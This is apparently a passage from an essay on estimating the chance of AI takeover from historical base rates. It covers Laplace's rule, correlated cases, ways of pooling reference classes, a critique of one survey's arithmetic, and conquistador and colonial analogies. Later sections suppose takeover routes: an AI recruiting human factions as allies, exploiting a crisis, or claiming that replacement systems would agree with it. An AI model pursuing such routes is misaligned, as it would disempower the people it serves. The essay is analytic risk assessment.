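Introductory textbooks teach a simpler interval, the plain share plus or minus 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) / *n*). For three wins in three, that gives 100 percent plus or minus zero. The formula can also be unreliable for less extreme results. Brown, Cai and DasGupta calculated that with 12 trials and a true chance of 50 percent, the 95 percent interval contains the true value only 85 percent of the time. They recommend three replacements, including the Jeffreys interval.

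Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same problem in small tests of language models. They simulated 100 true success rates, with 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sizes, the smallest having three observations. Intervals based on a uniform prior contained the true rate about as often as they should, even with three observations, while the textbook intervals fell well short. (The main simulation drew the true rates from a uniform distribution, which is the situation that suits a uniform prior best.)

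But an interval accounts only for chance variation in a small sample. The one for the three conquerors runs from 40 to 99 percent, and the estimates with six and twelve failures added, 36 and 24 percent, both fall below it because the calculation, though correct, treated a list of winners as the complete record. The intervals in the table also don't account for doubt about whether a puppet ruler counts, or whether AI resembles a Spanish expedition. A forecaster who thought the list might be missing anywhere from zero to twelve failures would need a range from about 7 to 99 percent, which is nearly the same as having no estimate.

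### Events that have never happened

For an event with no precedent, *k* is zero and the rule of succession gives 1/(*n* + 2). Tom Davidson, a researcher who has used the rule to forecast the arrival of AGI, objects that this usually overstates the chance. Before the first trial, *n* is also zero, so the rule gives the event a 50 percent chance of happening in its very first period. When builders finished the Gherkin, a London skyscraper, in 2003, the rule would have given it an even chance of collapsing within a year. Its chance of standing for ten years would have been

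1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11 = 1/11,

so it would have had a 91 percent chance of collapsing by 2013. Everyone knew better, because engineers design towers to stay up. As event-free years accumulate, the error shrinks, but it shrinks slowly.

Davidson's objection has a long history. The uniform prior relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when nothing favours one over another. Zabell notes that the economist John Maynard Keynes took a version of this principle to its logical conclusion when he asked whether every statement in Arabic has an even chance of being true for people who know no Arabic.

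Davidson's repair is to choose a sensible chance for the first period, using similar past events or common sense, and then update from there. The formula comes directly from the Beta prior. After *N* years without the event, the chance in the next year is *a* / (*a* + *b* + *N*). Set *a* to 1 and write *M* for *a* + *b*. The chance in the first year is then 1/*M*, and after *N* quiet years it is

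1 / (*N* + *M*).

Laplace's rule is the special case in which *M* is 2. Davidson's main text gives a slightly different formula, 1/(*N* + *M* + 2), which starts at 1/(*M* + 2) even though he says the first-year chance should be 1/*M*. The Beta prior in his footnote leads to the formula derived here. If *M* is 50, the formula derived here starts at 2 percent and the one in his main text starts at 1.9 percent, so the slip matters only when *M* is small.

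Forecasters can also change *a*. If *M* now stands for (*a* + *b*)/*a*, the first-year chance is still 1/*M*, and the chance after *N* quiet years is 1/(*M* + *N*/*a*). Setting *a* to one half makes each quiet year count twice, so the estimate falls faster.

### The record of AI itself

AI has not taken over any society so far, but the length of that record depends on the starting year. By the end of 2026, the record would be 70 years long if it started in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field; 14 years if it started in 2012, when neural networks became much better at recognising images; or 4 years if it started in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

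The chance of at least one takeover in the next *t* years is one minus the product of the chances of getting through each year without one. Under Laplace's rule, most of the terms cancel, which leaves *t* / (*N* + *t* + 1). The table gives the results for the next ten years under Laplace's rule and under Davidson's repair, which here uses an illustrative first-year chance of one in 300.

| Record starts in | Quiet years | Laplace, counting in years | Laplace, counting in months | Repaired, in years |
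|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 70 | 12% | 12% | 2.6% |
| 2012 | 14 | 40% | 42% | 3.1% |
| 2022 | 4 | 67% | 71% | 3.2% |

Laplace's rule gives between 12 and 71 percent, depending mostly on the start date the forecaster chooses. The correction removes nearly all of this disagreement, but only because years without an event now have little influence and the estimate comes almost entirely from the prior. A prior first-year chance of one in 30 would give between 9 and 23 percent, depending on the start date, and one in 3,000 would give about 0.3 percent.

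The historical cases can help a forecaster choose *M*. Suppose the 20 chartered companies lasted an average of 60 years each (an invented figure). The strict definition then gives one takeover in 1,200 company-years, so *M* might be about 1,200. With a record starting in 2022, the chance that a given AI developer's systems take over within ten years would be about 0.8 percent. This calculation treats a year of an AI developer as equivalent to a year of a trading company, which is a large assumption.

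In this table, the start date matters much more than the unit, but the unit matters a lot when the record is only one or two units long. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) describes two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and estimates a 33 percent chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 48 percent. They disagree because the first started by assuming an even chance of an earthquake in the first decade, and the second an even chance in the first year.

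Sevilla and Erdil solve this by treating time as continuous. After *S* events in a fixed period of *T* years, they put the chance of no event in the next *t* years at

(1 + *t*/*T*)^−(*S*+1).

For AI, this gives a ten-year takeover risk of 12.5, 42 or 71 percent, without requiring a choice between years and months as the unit of time. The start date still matters as much as before, and they warn that the formula gives too high a probability when there was good reason to expect a long wait.

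Calendar time may be the wrong measure, because people use AI much more than they used to. Suppose use doubles every year and each unit of use carries the same small risk. Next year's use would about equal that of all previous years combined, so the formula would give a 50 percent chance of takeover in that year alone. Over ten years, cumulative use would grow about a thousandfold and the chance would be 99.9 percent. These figures follow from the same reasoning and the same record of no takeovers, but the prior is much too weak to support this much extrapolation.

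More fundamentally, most of those 70 years were probably not trials, since early AI systems could not have taken over anything. If no AI system so far has been capable of a takeover, the number of trials is zero whatever the start date, and the absence of a takeover is no evidence about systems that are capable of one. If some recent systems could have taken over and didn't, their restraint or our safeguards partly explain the absence of a takeover, but only in those few years.

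Another problem with Laplace's rule is that it makes every event certain in the long run, since *t* / (*N* + *t* + 1) approaches 1 as *t* grows. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers 2023) discusses the biologist's alternative, which leaves some probability on an unbroken record never breaking. For AI, suppose we give takeover a 50 percent chance of being impossible and use Laplace's uniform prior for the other 50 percent. After 70 quiet years, the probability that takeover is impossible rises to 71/72, or nearly 99 percent. This is far too reassuring, again because of the uniform prior, which makes an early takeover so likely that the quiet years become strong evidence that takeover is impossible. If we instead use a prior with a first-year chance of one in 300 for the other 50 percent, the same 70 years raise the probability of impossibility only from 50 to 55 percent.

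### From one year to fifty

People planning for AI usually want a probability for a decade or a lifetime, not for one year. The East India Company is a convenient example, with one takeover in about 165 years. If the yearly chance is exactly 1 in 165, the chance of at least one takeover in 50 years is

1 − (164/165)^50,

or about 26 percent.

With a uniform prior, the average yearly chance is 2/167, almost twice as high. A forecaster who treated that average as certain would get 1 − (165/167)^50, or 45 percent. But one takeover in 165 years is very weak evidence about the rate, so the forecaster should keep updating as quiet years go by. The chance is 2/167 in the first year, 2/168 in the second if the first was quiet, 2/169 in the third, and so on. Multiplying the chances of getting through all 50 years gives

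(165 × 166) / (215 × 216),

or 59 percent, which leaves a 41 percent chance of a takeover.

Uncertainty about the yearly chance of a takeover lowers the probability of at least one takeover over a long period. Suppose the yearly chance is either zero or 2 percent, and both are equally likely. The average is 1 percent, and for a single year only the average matters. Over a century, a fixed yearly chance of 1 percent would give a 63 percent chance of at least one takeover. But the chance over a century is zero if the yearly chance is zero, and 87 percent if it is 2 percent, which averages to only 43 percent. The average is lower because some of the risk in the 2 percent case is of second and third takeovers, which don't raise the probability of at least one. Theّ chance of no takeover in *t* years, (1 − *p*)^*t*, is a convex function of the yearly chance *p*, so its average is higher than its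 value at the average *p*.

The gap widens over longer periods. Over another 165 years, the Company's figures would be 86 percent if we treat the average rate as certain and 75 percent if we include the uncertainty. For the same reason, it is a mistake to convert someone's 50-year estimate into a yearly one as if the rate were known.

In this example, though, the choice of prior matters more than the averaging. The Jeffreys prior gives a 50-year probability of 33 percent instead of 41. The takeover itself arguably shouldn't count either, since a forecaster who picked the Company *because* it conquered Bengal was bound to find one. Sevilla and Erdil give similar advice for cases where forecasters use the first event to choose where their period starts. Subtracting one event in their formula lowers the 50-year probability to 23 percent.

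All these conversions assume that the rate stays constant, whether or not we know it. If the danger from AI is concentrated in the few years when AI systems first become capable of taking over, it is better to estimate one probability for the whole transition.

### When one case copies another

Drawing up the table of conquests meant treating each expedition as a separate toss of the same coin. The rule of succession needs only a slightly weaker assumption, which Zabell calls exchangeability. It means that the probability of a sequence depends only on how many takeovers it contains, not on their order, so two takeovers followed by a failure must be as likely as a takeover, a failure and then another takeover.

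The victories of Cortés and Pizarro are not fully independent cases, because the first expedition influenced the second. Kokotajlo presumes that Pizarro learned from Cortés, since he used much the same strategy. He adds that the Spanish had already practised on the Canary Islands and that the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for more than a century. If Cortés had died in Tenochtitlán, Pizarro would have had a worse plan and perhaps fewer volunteers.

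Anthropologists have worried about treating related cases as independent since the nineteenth century, when Francis Galton pointed out that societies often inherit or borrow their customs. *Parasites and politics* explains his point that traits from a common source are copies of the original, not independent results of the same cause. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* points out that nations are not statistically independent either, yet researchers who compare them still usually treat each as a separate data point.

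Statisticians measure the damage with the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the related ones. For *n* cases in which every pair has a correlation of ρ, it is

*n* / (1 + ρ(*n* − 1)),

and Faes, Molenberghs and colleagues (2009), in *The Effective Sample Size and an Alternative Small-Sample Degrees-of-Freedom Method*, show that this also holds for yes-or-no outcomes. If ρ is 0, all the cases count in full. If ρ is 1, they count as one case. For the three conquerors, a correlation of 0.2 leaves about 2.1 cases, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves 1.5.

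A rough way to use the result is to shrink the number of takeovers and the number of trials by the same proportion. With ρ at 0.5, three takeovers in three trials become 1.5 in 1.5, and Laplace's rule gives 2.5/3.5, or 71 percent instead of 80. The interval widens from 40–99 percent to 23–99 percent.

It may be more realistic to group the cases first, since Cortés and Pizarro were much more closely connected to each other than to Albuquerque. Faes and colleagues calculate the effective size of each group separately and add the results. If the correlation is 0.5 between Cortés and Pizarro and zero between either of them and Albuquerque, the three cases count as 2/1.5 + 1, or about 2.3, independent cases.

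Dependence can do more harm in a larger sample. The chartered companies copied one another's charters, ships and methods, and their governments fought in the same wars. Even if the correlation between any two is only 0.1, the 20 companies count as 6.9 independent cases, and no number of similar companies could count as more than 10, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as *n* grows. Applying Laplace's rule to the reduced counts raises the strict estimate from 9 to 15 percent, because less evidence leaves the estimate closer to the 50 percent at which the uniform prior starts. A forecaster who had begun with one imaginary takeover and 19 imaginary failures would get 5 percent both before and after the correction.

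Nobody can measure the correlation from three victories, because the calculation needs variation in the outcomes. But Hernando de Soto learned from Pizarro firsthand and still conquered nothing, which suggests that the correlation was well below 1 and that Pizarro's victory added some information of its own. A forecaster could reasonably try correlations of 0.2 and 0.5 and report both results.

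## Combining several reference classes into one number

A forecaster who has worked out separate takeover rates for chartered companies, conquistadors and feared inventions still has to combine them into a single probability. The obvious way is to average them, but when some of the rates are very small, different kinds of average can give results that differ by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

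### Two kinds of average

For a weighted arithmetic mean, the forecaster gives each class a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and then adds up the weighted probabilities:

pooled probability = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ.

For a geometric mean of odds, the forecaster first turns each probability *p* into odds, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), so that 20 percent becomes 0.25. The pooled odds are

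*o*₁^*w*₁ × *o*₂^*w*₂ × … × *o*ₙ^*w*ₙ,

and dividing them by one plus themselves gives a probability again. (Averaging the logarithms of the odds comes to the same thing, so some writers call this log-odds or logit averaging.)

Suppose three classes have equal weight. Two have invented rates of 30 and 5 percent, and the third has a much lower one.

| Rate in the lowest class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
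|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 11.7% | 2.7% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 11.7% | 0.28% | 5% |
| 0 | 11.7% | 0 | 5% |

Cutting the lowest rate a thousandfold makes almost no difference to the arithmetic mean, but it cuts the geometric mean about tenfold.

The right average depends on why the reference classes disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who asks two experts for a probability, hears 10 percent from one and 1 percent from the other, and has no idea which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5 percent and the geometric mean is 3.2 percent. If one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the ordinary rules of probability give the arithmetic mean.

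Reference classes often disagree in much the same way. Either conquistadors or inventions may be a good guide to AI, and the forecaster weights each class by the probability that it is the right guide. If there is a one in three chance that the 30 percent class is the right guide, the overall risk is at least 10 percent, however low the other rates are. But the geometric mean is below 10 percent in every row of the table.

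The geometric mean makes more sense for people who have seen different evidence about the same thing. In *Geometric Pooling*, the philosophers Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people with the same prior who watch different tosses of one coin. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30. If they pool their beliefs about the coin's bias geometrically, the result is what one person would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. That is the right proportion of heads, but it counts only half the evidence, because they saw 200 tosses between them. A forecaster with two separate lists of the same kind of expedition can avoid this loss by combining the lists before calculating anything.

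Tests on real forecasts haven't shown which pooling rule is best. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) cites studies in which taking the geometric mean and then pushing it further from 50 percent improved scores in forecasting tournaments. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which combines repeated forecasts by an AI system, found that averaging log-odds did not consistently beat averaging probabilities. These results may not apply to reference classes, because a very low forecast from a well-informed person may reflect inside knowledge, while a very low rate in a reference class may only reflect how someone defined the class. The arithmetic mean is therefore probably the better default for rival classes.

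Forecasters should convert every rate to the full period of the forecast before averaging. Averaging the yearly rates first overstates the long-run chance, as it did for the East India Company.

### Zeros

Any class without a takeover has a plain rate of zero, and a single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the "veto effect". *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which combines forecasts by language models, applies the veto to the simple average too. Its convention is that one forecast of 0 makes the result 0, unless another forecast is 1, which makes the result 0.5. Finding no takeovers among twenty inventions doesn't show that a takeover is impossible, so it doesn't justify a veto the way that knowing it was impossible would.

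One remedy is to estimate each rate with Laplace's rule or the Jeffreys prior, neither of which ever gives exactly zero. Another is to winsorise, which means replacing each zero with the smallest nonzero figure in the set, but the answer then depends on that one figure.

Freitas-Groff winsorises in his survey of reference classes for superhuman AI, and one of his calculations shows how much this can change the result. To estimate the chance that AI kills eight billion people, he fitted twelve curves to records of deaths in past AI incidents, and nine gave a chance of zero. Over fifty years, the arithmetic mean is 0.07 percent with the zeros left in and 0.16 percent with them replaced. The geometric mean rises from zero to 0.14 percent. He warns that none of the twelve curves passed a goodness-of-fit test, so there is very little evidence for the replacement value.

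### The 2023 survey

Freitas-Groff believed that nobody had attempted such a survey for superhuman AI. He collected figures for human extinction and for what he calls takeover, the share of the resources otherwise available to humans that AI would come to control. Takeover in this sense is looser than disempowerment, and he notes that it could even improve humanity's prospects.

Besides new species, inventions and organisations, his classes include known extinction threats (asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks), existing AI systems, and defective products such as recalled cars, drugs and meat. He started with equal weights, reduced them where two figures were largely redundant, and occasionally adjusted them by intuition. Among the classes, he gave the most weight to new species, then to known extinction threats, and far less to the rest.

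The table shows his results for the first fifty years of superhuman AI.

| Class | Control, arithmetic | Control, geometric | Extinction, arithmetic | Extinction, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | 5.99% | 0.0141% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Governments and corporations | 20.0% | 29.4% | – | – |
| Inventions | 13.7% | 9.2% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Existing AI systems | 30.5% | 55.8% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
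| Known extinction threats | – | – | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Defective products | – | – | 2.29% | 0.06% |
| Weighted average | 15.7% | 25.8% | 3.75% | 0.03% |

His headline figures are that AI will control between 5 and 60 percent of current human resources, with a mean of about 16 to 26 percent, and that the chance of human extinction by 2070 is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with a mean of about 0.03 to 4 percent. The two ends of each mean's range are the geometric and arithmetic averages in the bottom row, not a margin of error. For extinction, the choice of average changes the answer more than a hundredfold.

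He also gives figures for the first ten years and for the whole future. Converting the history of a species to these periods is hard, because humans controlled practically nothing in their first fifty years, while AI might move much faster. He therefore gives half the weight to calendar time, in which the human share after fifty years is about zero. He gives the other half to a timescale based on computation, in which fifty years is enough for AI to do everything humans have done so far. As a result, his fifty-year control figures for species are exactly half his eventual ones.

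### Eight apes or 450 primates

The figures for species vary so much because Freitas-Groff was unsure how many species should count as trials. Half of all species of large animals died out soon after humans arrived. But humans are only one of eight living species of great ape, and as far as he knows the other seven have never driven another species extinct. The average for a great ape species is therefore 50/8, or 6.25 percent. If all of the roughly 450 primate species count, the average is 0.11 percent.

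His reference class included all three figures. Taken alone and weighted equally, they have an arithmetic mean of 18.8 percent and a geometric mean of 4.0 percent. The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the human record, while the lemur record counts equally in the geometric mean.

Dividing by the number of species does avoid counting only the successes, which is the same mistake as listing only the successful conquistadors. But a lemur is a strange example of a failed attempt at dominance, since it never had the abilities that make people worry about AI. Freitas-Groff recognises this problem. He writes that humans may be a special case among animals, but that they are also probably the most intelligent animal, which could mean that superintelligent AI is *more* dangerous to humans than humans have been to other species.

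For control of resources, the two means are much further apart, at 5.99 and 0.0141 percent, and most of the gap appears to come from a mistake. The lowest human share in this class is 0.016 percent, for humans and their domesticated species as a share of all living matter. Dividing it by 450 gives about 1 part in 3 million, but the survey's minimum is far lower, at about 1 part in 13 billion over fifty years. Dividing 0.016 percent by 8, 450, 4 and 72 (the last two are the numbers of great ape and primate genera) and halving the result gives exactly that minimum. These four divisors are supposed to be alternatives, but the spreadsheet seems to have applied them all in succession, which made the smallest figure 2,304 times too small.

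The survey lists nine human shares, and dividing each in four ways brings the total to 45 figures, including the original shares. With equal weights, dividing cumulatively gives an arithmetic mean of 5.5 percent and a geometric mean of 0.011 percent, close to the published results. Dividing by one number at a time gives 6.9 and 0.6 percent. Uncertainty about apes and primates therefore accounts for only about an elevenfold gap between the two means, while the published gap is more than 400-fold. The mistake of dividing cumulatively has little effect on the arithmetic mean, which is another reason to prefer it when some of the inputs are this rough.

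### Two impossible averages

The arithmetic mean for existing AI systems, 30.5 percent, is lower than the stated minimum for the class, 34.3 percent. No set of weights that adds up to 1 can produce an average outside the range of the figures. The seven figures in the class, which extrapolate estimates of how much work machines could do, actually run from 52 to 69 percent and have a plain mean of 58. Weights that added up to only about a half would explain the published number. A copy of the survey in Freitas-Groff's own online files has the same error. (In the ten-year version of this class, the stated minimum is higher than the maximum.)

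The overall geometric mean of 25.8 percent is also suspect, and it matters more because it sets the upper end of the headline range. The problem is clearest when this mean is compared with the figures for the other periods.

| Overall average | First 10 years | First 50 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, arithmetic | 14.1% | 15.7% | 33.0% |
| Control, geometric | 0.8% | 25.8% | 3.3% |
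| Extinction, arithmetic | 1.0% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| Extinction, geometric | 0.007% | 0.03% | 0.13% |

Every other row rises steadily. Nothing in the method would make AI's share of resources peak and then shrink, though that could conceivably happen. Pooling the four published geometric means with equal weights gives 5.0 percent, the highest possible result if no class has more weight than species. A misplaced decimal point would explain all of this, since 2.58 percent fits between 0.8 and 3.3. If that guess is right, the headline mean for control should be about 3 to 16 percent instead of 16 to 26.

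### A share is not a chance

Even with correct arithmetic, the average for control would be hard to interpret because it mixes two kinds of quantity. The figures for species and organisations are shares of resources, while the figure for inventions is the chance that a major invention transforms society. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that this is "quite a different way of thinking".

AI's expected share of the world's resources does not determine the probability of disempowerment. If AI is certain to control 20 percent of resources, its expected share is 20 percent. Its expected share is the same if it has a 20 percent chance of controlling everything and otherwise controls nothing, but only in this second case could humans lose control of the world. A forecaster therefore has to decide how large a share would amount to disempowerment and then estimate the chance that AI's share exceeds it.

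Some of the shares are also doubtful measures of control. The figures for organisations include the 99.9 percent of people who are citizens of some state, but a state doesn't control everything its citizens have. With equal weights, this one entry raises the eventual geometric mean for organisations from 34 to 60 percent, and the arithmetic mean from 37 to 46. Figures near 100 percent distort a geometric mean of odds as much as figures near zero do. The class for existing AI has a similar weakness, because a company that automates half its work still owns the machines and can usually switch them off.

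### Adding colonial conquest

None of the survey's classes covers colonial conquest. Freitas-Groff considered using the disappearance of indigenous peoples, and mentions a projection that 90 percent of minority languages will die out. He excluded these cases because much of the loss is assimilation, which is not much like extinction. That is a fair reason to leave them out of the extinction estimate, but a community can be assimilated because it lost control of its schools and laws, so the same evidence might well belong in an estimate of disempowerment.

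It is easy to see what a colonial class would do to the fifty-year average. If the new class has rate *c* and weight *w*, and the old classes keep their relative weights, then

new average = old average + *w* × (*c* − old average).

Laplace's rule gives a rate of 30 percent for two conquests, Mexico and Peru, and six failed expeditions, which is reasonable for illustration. Giving this rate a weight of one-fifth raises the arithmetic average from 15.7 to 18.6 percent. It raises the published geometric average from 25.8 to 26.6 percent, or from 2.6 to 4.4 percent if the published figure has a misplaced decimal point.

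The increase of about three percentage points is small compared with the uncertainty in the rate. The 95 percent interval for two successes in eight trials runs from 7 to 60 percent, and those two rates would give averages of 14 and 25 percent. Using the chartered companies instead, at 9 percent, would lower the average to 14.4 percent. So whether the survey understates the danger by ignoring colonialism depends on which colonial record is used.

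The weight matters too. Raising it to one-half would bring the average to 22.9 percent. Using two colonial classes with a weight of one-fifth each would give 21.4 percent, and using three would give 24.3. Freitas-Groff's rule of cutting the weights of redundant classes is a good defence against this double counting, because conquistadors and trading companies overlap enough that they should probably share one weight.

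This exercise confuses shares with chances, as the survey does. The new average combines a 30 percent chance of takeover per expedition with the share of land that humans use and the share of work that machines might do. The exercise shows how sensitive the average is to adding a colonial class, but the resulting 18.6 percent isn't a probability of disempowerment.

### What the survey is still good for

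Freitas-Groff called his work a rough, non-academic exercise, admitted to playing "a bit fast and loose" with the exact model, and expected to revise it. He invited readers to copy the spreadsheet and try their own weights, and wanted them to adjust the results using other arguments about AI. He thought the record of existing AI systems was close to useless for estimating extinction, and that product defects were not much better.

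Several of his conclusions don't depend on the faulty averages. Only one kind of evidence in the survey, the loss of megafauna such as mammoths and giant sloths after humans arrived, puts the chance of extinction at around 50 percent or more. Any claim that history supports such a high number therefore relies heavily on that evidence. The risk looks negligible only under a narrow selection of classes. He concluded that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large", and that risks in the single digits or low double digits are consistent with the record.

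The survey also gives some reason to expect loss of control to be more likely than extinction, since states, companies and inventions have gained great influence over people's lives without wiping out humanity. He expected the risk of existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, to fall between his figures for extinction and control. That is plausible, but the two figures are far apart and the higher one isn't a probability.

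His most useful comparison may be one that doesn't pool reference classes. Humans seem to have wiped out 62 to 80 percent of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11 to 26 percent in Africa and Eurasia. He compares this to the worry that AI capabilities could jump very quickly. Both groups of animals faced the same newcomer, so the difference gives some evidence about the effect of sudden arrival, which would be lost in an average over apes, asteroids and recalled cars.

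## Adjusting a historical rate for the differences between colonists and AI

By Laplace's rule, two conquests and six failed expeditions give a takeover rate of 30 percent. That rate comes from sixteenth-century Spaniards with horses and steel swords, and AI systems differ from them in many ways. In *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, Ryan Beck advises forecasters to ask whether the underlying conditions have changed dramatically, and to keep the base rate if in doubt. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, annual inflation had passed 5 percent in 15 of the previous 73 years and in none of the last 30, which suggested a 0 to 20 percent chance of it happening again. But the pandemic had changed the conditions, and Beck, a professional forecaster, admits he stuck too closely to base rates and missed the surge. The conditions have clearly changed with AI too, and the hard part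 is deciding which changes matter and by how much.

### Why the colonists won

Most of the causes in this table come from Daniel Kokotajlo's account of the conquistadors or from the long discussion that followed it.

| Proposed cause | What it did for the colonists | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Horses, steel and ships won battles against larger forces | Better software for drones, cyberattacks and persuasion |
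| Diplomacy and experience | They had seized islands and ports before | Wide knowledge of politics and history, but no practice at takeover |
| Local allies | Allies supplied most of the soldiers | Governments or firms that gain by working with AI |
| Divided hosts | Rulers feared each other more than the newcomers | Rival states and rival AI developers |
| Disease | Epidemics killed leaders and spread chaos | An engineered pandemic, or some other crisis |
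| Support from home | Reinforcements came, or seemed likely to | Later AI systems, if they took the same side |

People disagree about how large the colonists' technological advantage was. Kokotajlo thought it was real but not overwhelming. A reader replied by citing a military historian's view that Indigenous American armies were thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia, and that horses, metal weapons, ocean-going ships or disciplined infantry might each have been enough to win. If the historian is right, the conquests of Mexico and Peru are precedents for a newcomer with a huge lead, and a forecaster who expects AI to have only a small lead should lower the rate.

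Humans may be better prepared for AI than the Aztecs and Incas were for the Spanish. Kokotajlo gives the example of Japan in the 1850s, when an American fleet under Commodore Perry arrived to force the country open. The Dutch had warned the Japanese government that Perry was coming, and the man in charge stayed well away from the visitors, unlike the Aztec and Inca emperors. Japan then modernised and kept its independence. Kokotajlo didn't want to rely heavily on this explanation, but people have been writing about AI takeover for decades, so in this respect they look more like the Japanese than the Incas.

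On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman said that human factions could do much of the work of an AI takeover, as native allies did for the Spanish in Mexico, and pointed out that the Spanish gradually subjugated those allies too. This is plausible, but it doesn't by itself justify raising the rate. If the colonists in the reference class usually had local allies and faced divided societies, the rate already reflects those advantages. The forecaster should adjust only where AI differs from the average case in the reference class, which has to include failed attempts.

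It is harder to find an AI equivalent for the support colonists had from home. Cortés had defied his superiors, but he could still claim to speak for a powerful king who would send more men. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI system could make a similar claim by telling people that any system they built to replace it would give the same advice. But an AI system also needs electricity, chips and repairs, and at first these would all come from the society it was trying to take over. It would be vulnerable in the same way as the East India Company in the 1680s, when the Mughals could close its warehouses.

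### The dispute over disease

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, raised the best-known objection to Kokotajlo's argument. Drawing on Charles Mann, Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond, he concluded that the American empires fell mainly because of smallpox, measles, influenza, typhus and plague. Europeans had some immunity because they had lived with these diseases for centuries, and there were few American diseases for them to catch. In Peru, smallpox arrived before the Spanish and killed the emperor and his heir in about 1526. The resulting war over the succession was still under way when Pizarro arrived.

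Barnett also pointed to Africa. Europeans reached its coasts before they reached America, but they didn't conquer most of it until the late nineteenth century. He thought many African societies had technology no better than that of the Aztecs or Incas. But they had immunity to Old World diseases, while Europeans died of malaria until they had quinine.

Kokotajlo replied that disease hadn't helped Albuquerque. He also argued that an epidemic works indirectly, by weakening and disrupting a society, and could hardly have cut the empires' strength by more than 90 percent. If he had originally claimed that a small force could take over a region 10,000 times its size, this correction would lower the figure to 1,000 times, which is still remarkable. He thought that malaria in Africa supported his argument, because the Europeans' failure there would have suggested that their technology and cunning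 were inadequate if they had been healthy, but they were sick.

Barnett thought that a society that had lost 90 percent of its people had more or less stopped existing, and he could imagine an Inca expedition taking Madrid if Spain had suffered such a loss. Another reader suggested that the two men disagreed about how much power a society loses when that many people die. Kokotajlo assumed a loss of about 90 percent, while Barnett seemed to have in mind 99.9 percent or more, because nobody would be left to give orders. At 99.9 percent, the 10,000-fold disadvantage shrinks to tenfold, and the conquest is much less surprising.

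Kokotajlo added a caveat to his post saying that small forces can conquer large regions "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", though he thought such times were common. After reading several histories, he withdrew the caveat and wrote that his original claims were correct. When asked which three books had persuaded him, he listed a history of the conquests of Mexico and Peru, a book about the Portuguese whose title he couldn't quite remember, and Mann's *1493*, which Barnett had cited for the opposite conclusion.

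The retraction is better supported for Mexico than for Peru. Cortés had won his main allies and taken the Aztec emperor hostage before smallpox arrived, but in Peru the epidemic came first and helped to start the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Albuquerque is a weak counterexample because he took only ports. Bengal is a better one, since the Company took control of its revenue without the help of an epidemic, and fever had killed most of the Company's own men there in the 1680s. Barnett objected that the British conquered India centuries later, with a large technological lead and big fleets. Kokotajlo answered that the British were heavily outnumbered at Plassey and that their fleets were a result of earlier conquests. The African evidence is largely inconclusive, partly because malaria is consistent with both explanations and partly because many African armies had iron weapons and some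 had cavalry, while the Aztecs and Incas had neither.

A forecaster can allow for the dispute without resolving it. If Barnett is right, the 30 percent rate applies only to societies in severe disorder, and the rate elsewhere is close to zero. With a one in five chance that advanced AI arrives during such a crisis, the estimate falls to 6 percent. If Kokotajlo's final position is right, it stays at 30 percent. A forecaster who finds them equally convincing would use the average, 18 percent. This calculation assumes that the crisis is unrelated to AI. Barnett thought the real lesson of the conquests was that AI might cause a pandemic itself, in which case the chance of a crisis would be part of the danger from AI.

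### What the hosts had to bargain with

Some conquered societies fared worse than others. In *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, Claire Zabel compares Mexico with New Zealand and Australia. She is a layperson, and her reading on Mexico started with a novel, but the contrast between the two British colonies is instructive.

The Māori of New Zealand farmed, lived more densely than Aboriginal Australians and had chiefs the British could negotiate with. They bought guns through trade, built sophisticated forts, and held off larger British forces in several battles. The British therefore had reason to avoid a full war, and they also valued the Māori as trading partners. In 1840 the Crown and many chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, which recognised some Māori land rights. The English version gave away much more sovereignty than the Māori one, and the Māori still lost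 the vast majority of their land. But they kept more of their land, culture and legal standing than Aboriginal Australians, most of whom lived in small nomadic bands. The British treated Australia as *terra nullius*, land belonging to nobody.

Zabel concludes that a weaker society does better if the technological gap is small, if it quickly adopts the newcomer's technology, if its people act together, and if it can show that conquest would be expensive. She admits that New Zealand also benefited from being settled by Britain about fifty years after Australia, when the treatment of Aboriginal people had become an embarrassment and a humanitarian movement was influential in London. Because the two colonies differ in so many ways, we can't tell from them how much each difference mattered. Mexico is even less encouraging, because Zabel found it hard to say what the emperor Moctezuma should have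 done, even with centuries of hindsight. The Tlaxcalans, who sided with Cortés, at least won exemptions from tribute and the right to bear arms.

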